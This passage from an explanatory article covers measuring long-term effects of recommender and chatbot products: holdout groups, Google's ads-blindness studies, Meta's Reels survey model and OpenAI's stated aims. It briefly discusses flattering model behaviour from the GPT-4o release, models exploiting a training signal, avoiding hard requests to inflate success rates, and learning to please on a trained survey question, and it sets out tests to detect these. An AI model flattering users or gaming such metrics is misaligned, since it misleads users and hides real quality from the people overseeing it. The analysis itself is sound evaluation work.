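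Comparing users with a holdout group misses any harm that reaches both groups. On a video app, for example, creators adapt to the ranking that most people see, and the holdout group watches their videos too. A holdout group of only existing customers also doesn't measure how the product affects people who join later, so the team needs to add new users to it at random.

### Separating what users learn from the immediate effect

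Even a long A/B test mixes a model's immediate effect with the habits people form while using it. Google's search-ads team had to separate the two because people who see poor ads learn to ignore ads, which the team calls ads blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to measure this learned behaviour.

The first is to end the experiment by giving both groups the same version. If one group has had extra ads for three months and both now see the usual number, any remaining difference in how they click must come from what they saw before. This is simple and reliable, but it produces no result until the experiment is over.

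The second method adds a group of people who see the extra ads for only one day. Google identifies browsers by cookies, small files that a website stores on a user's device. Each day it draws a new random set of cookies from a large pool that nearly always gets the usual ads. That day, this group and the long-term group see the same extra ads, so the difference between them measures what the long-term group has learned so far.

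In this invented example, the extra ads raise revenue at first and lower it in the end:

| Group | Revenue per user, usual ads = 100 |
|---|---|
| Extra ads for one day | 108 |
| Extra ads for two weeks | 105 |
| Extra ads until habits settle | 97 |

The immediate effect is +8 and the learned effect is 97 − 108 = −11, so the total is −3. Google's measurements of learning followed smooth curves that approached a new level, and the example assumes that about a quarter of the learning has happened after two weeks. A two-week A/B test would therefore measure a gain of 5%, and the company would show more ads.

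Hohnhold and colleagues conclude that more ads do not mean more money in the long run, although short tests might suggest they do. The effect was strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. They report that this benefited both users and the business. Google had also changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to people's satisfaction after clicking an ad.

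Each study typically took about three months, so the team built a model to predict the long-term effect from short-term measurements. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the main influence on this effect was the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, measured by the ads' relevance and the pages they led to. The model had few studies to learn from, and it didn't cover changes to the page design, whose effects were much harder to predict. People who delete their cookies also drop out of the long-term group. The researchers doubt that this explains their results, since they see no reason why ad quality would predict such a bias.

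A chatbot company could use the same design by giving some users the new model permanently and others for one random day. If the permanent group sends more follow-up messages than the one-day group on the same day, the permanent group has changed how it uses the chatbot. But if the chatbot stores information from earlier conversations, the groups also differ in what it has stored about them. The company would need to switch off memory for some users to tell these effects apart.

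### Asking users again and again

Google's experiments measure only behaviour, so a team still has to ask users what they think. It should ask a fresh random sample the same question every month, include the holdout group, and try to reach people who have stopped using the product. These surveys have the usual problems of cost and unrepresentative answers.

Facebook asks viewers of Reels, its short videos, to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. The company shows the question during randomly chosen viewing sessions and weights the answers to correct for sampling and for people who don't respond. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when the company's earlier rules for inferring interest classified a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time.

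Meta converted the survey answers to yes or no and trained a small model to predict them from the main ranking model's existing predictions and new information about users and videos. This let the company use a few thousand answers a day to predict responses for videos and viewers that no survey had covered.

| | Earlier rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions overall | 59.5% | 71.5% |
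| Predicted matches that viewers confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the rated videos were real matches. Predicting no match for every video would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules.

Meta added the new score to its final ranking formula, so videos with a higher predicted match rank higher. It also used the model to find more candidate videos for each person. In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention and more niche videos in people's feeds.

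This is good evidence that a small amount of survey data can improve a system trained on behaviour, but weaker evidence that people were more satisfied overall, because content can match someone's interests without being worth their time. The ratings in the A/B test also seem to come from the same kind of question that Meta trained on, so an error in how people answer it could affect both the training and the test. Meta lists bias in survey sampling and delivery among the remaining problems. A team using this method should keep a second question, such as whether people are glad they spent the time, and never train on it.

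### What OpenAI says it optimises ChatGPT for

In August 2025, a few months after withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said that less time in the product is often a sign of success, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

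The aim seems right, but OpenAI doesn't explain in the statement how it knows whether someone did what they came for. Return visits are easier to count but hard to interpret, as with Meta's six-hour label.

OpenAI has since repeated the part about time more firmly. Its January announcement of ads, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), included the sentence "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." In October it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and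 practice, so the stated aims don't appear to have changed much.

OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but it has given no figures for how it balances this against the user signals that Schechner and colleagues describe. A company can keep such a promise and still train too hard on approval.

Published averages don't help much in detecting heavy use either. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) also reports that fewer than 2% of teenagers use it for more than three hours without a break. If 2% of teenagers each used it for an extra hour a day, the average would rise by only 1.2 minutes. A guardrail for heavy use should therefore track the heaviest users separately.

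Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to go further and offer at least one optional mode optimised for long-term well-being. They accept that immediate preference is a reasonable target for coding or summarising, but they worry about advice on relationships, habits and hard decisions, where a pleasing answer can do harm over weeks. For example, someone who keeps asking whether an unresponsive date is interested may get a comforting reply each time and put off accepting that the date probably isn't.

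In the proposed mode, users would choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them. The assistant would explain its disagreements, and users could overrule it. The company would ask volunteers about regret or progress days or weeks later, rerun the same tests after every major update and disclose what each mode is optimised for. Anderson and colleagues suggest using the follow-ups for evaluation first, and training on them only after they have been validated.

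The paper considers the objection that such follow-ups are sparse, biased and bad for privacy. It proposes collecting little data, with consent, and points out that engagement also shapes people's lives but nobody audits it. It answers the charge of paternalism by saying that users would choose the mode and could leave it, though it concedes that defaults and labels can still steer people. The paper argues for such a mode but doesn't test it. People who choose to be challenged probably differ from those who most need it, so a company would have to offer the mode to a random group of users and compare that whole group, including those who declined, with users who weren't offered it.

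### From a symptom to a test

When the measures disagree, several causes are usually possible, and the team needs a test that would separate them.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Signal up, surveys flat | The model exploits the signal, or a change in length or speed moves it | Compare answers of equal length and speed, and read the highest-scoring ones |
| Shorter sessions, more returns | People finish sooner, or give up and try again | Check whether returning users repeat the same request |
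| Longer sessions, fewer returns | The product delays people or wears them out | Remove follow-up questions or autoplay for a random group |
| Success rate up, completed tasks down | The model avoids difficult requests | Count successes per request, including every failed or discarded attempt |
| Early gain fades over months | Novelty wears off, or users learn new habits | Compare long-term users of the new version with a one-day group |
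| Satisfaction up, number of users down | Dissatisfied people have left | Follow everyone who was present at the start, and survey those who left |
| Trained survey question up, other questions flat | The model has learned to please on that question | Ask new questions and check results that don't depend on opinion |
| Each release looks good, holdout shows no gain | Lucky results, overlapping changes or slow harm | Remove recent changes one at a time for random groups |

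Suppose, as in the second row, that sessions become 20% shorter and return visits rise by 10%. If most returning users ask about something new, the model is probably more useful. If most rephrase their earlier question, they probably left without an answer. The team can check by reading a few hundred conversations in a day, which is much faster than waiting for another A/B test.

### When several imperfect measures help

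An obvious objection is that every safeguard is another proxy, like a survey answer, so the company now has eight measures it can't trust instead of one.

Several measures help if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a company has three checks, each of which catches 60% of harmful releases. If their failures are independent, all three miss only

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

But suppose that 30% of harmful releases flatter users, and all three checks miss these because they depend on whether users are pleased. Each check can still catch 60% of harmful releases overall by doing better on the others, but together the three miss just over 30%. Adding more checks of the same kind would never bring that below 30%.

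Several measures failed together in the GPT-4o release, because a model that pleases people could do well on everything OpenAI's A/B tests measured. Willison (2025), a software developer who wrote about OpenAI's account of the release, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers who felt that something was off. The testers' impressions were vague, but they didn't depend on whether users liked the model.

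When choosing measures, a team can list what would raise each one without making anyone better off. If flattery is on the list for every measure, the team needs another measure, even a noisy one, that flattery can't affect.

Putting all the measures into the reward would undo much of this benefit, because training would then favour outputs that exploit them all at once, so some measures have to stay out permanently. Choosing which version to release still puts weaker pressure on those measures. A team that tests 50 versions and releases the one that passes every guardrail is also selecting for luck and for flaws the guardrails miss. The team can reduce this effect by keeping one survey question or set of test conversations unseen until a final check, and replacing it once it has influenced several releases.
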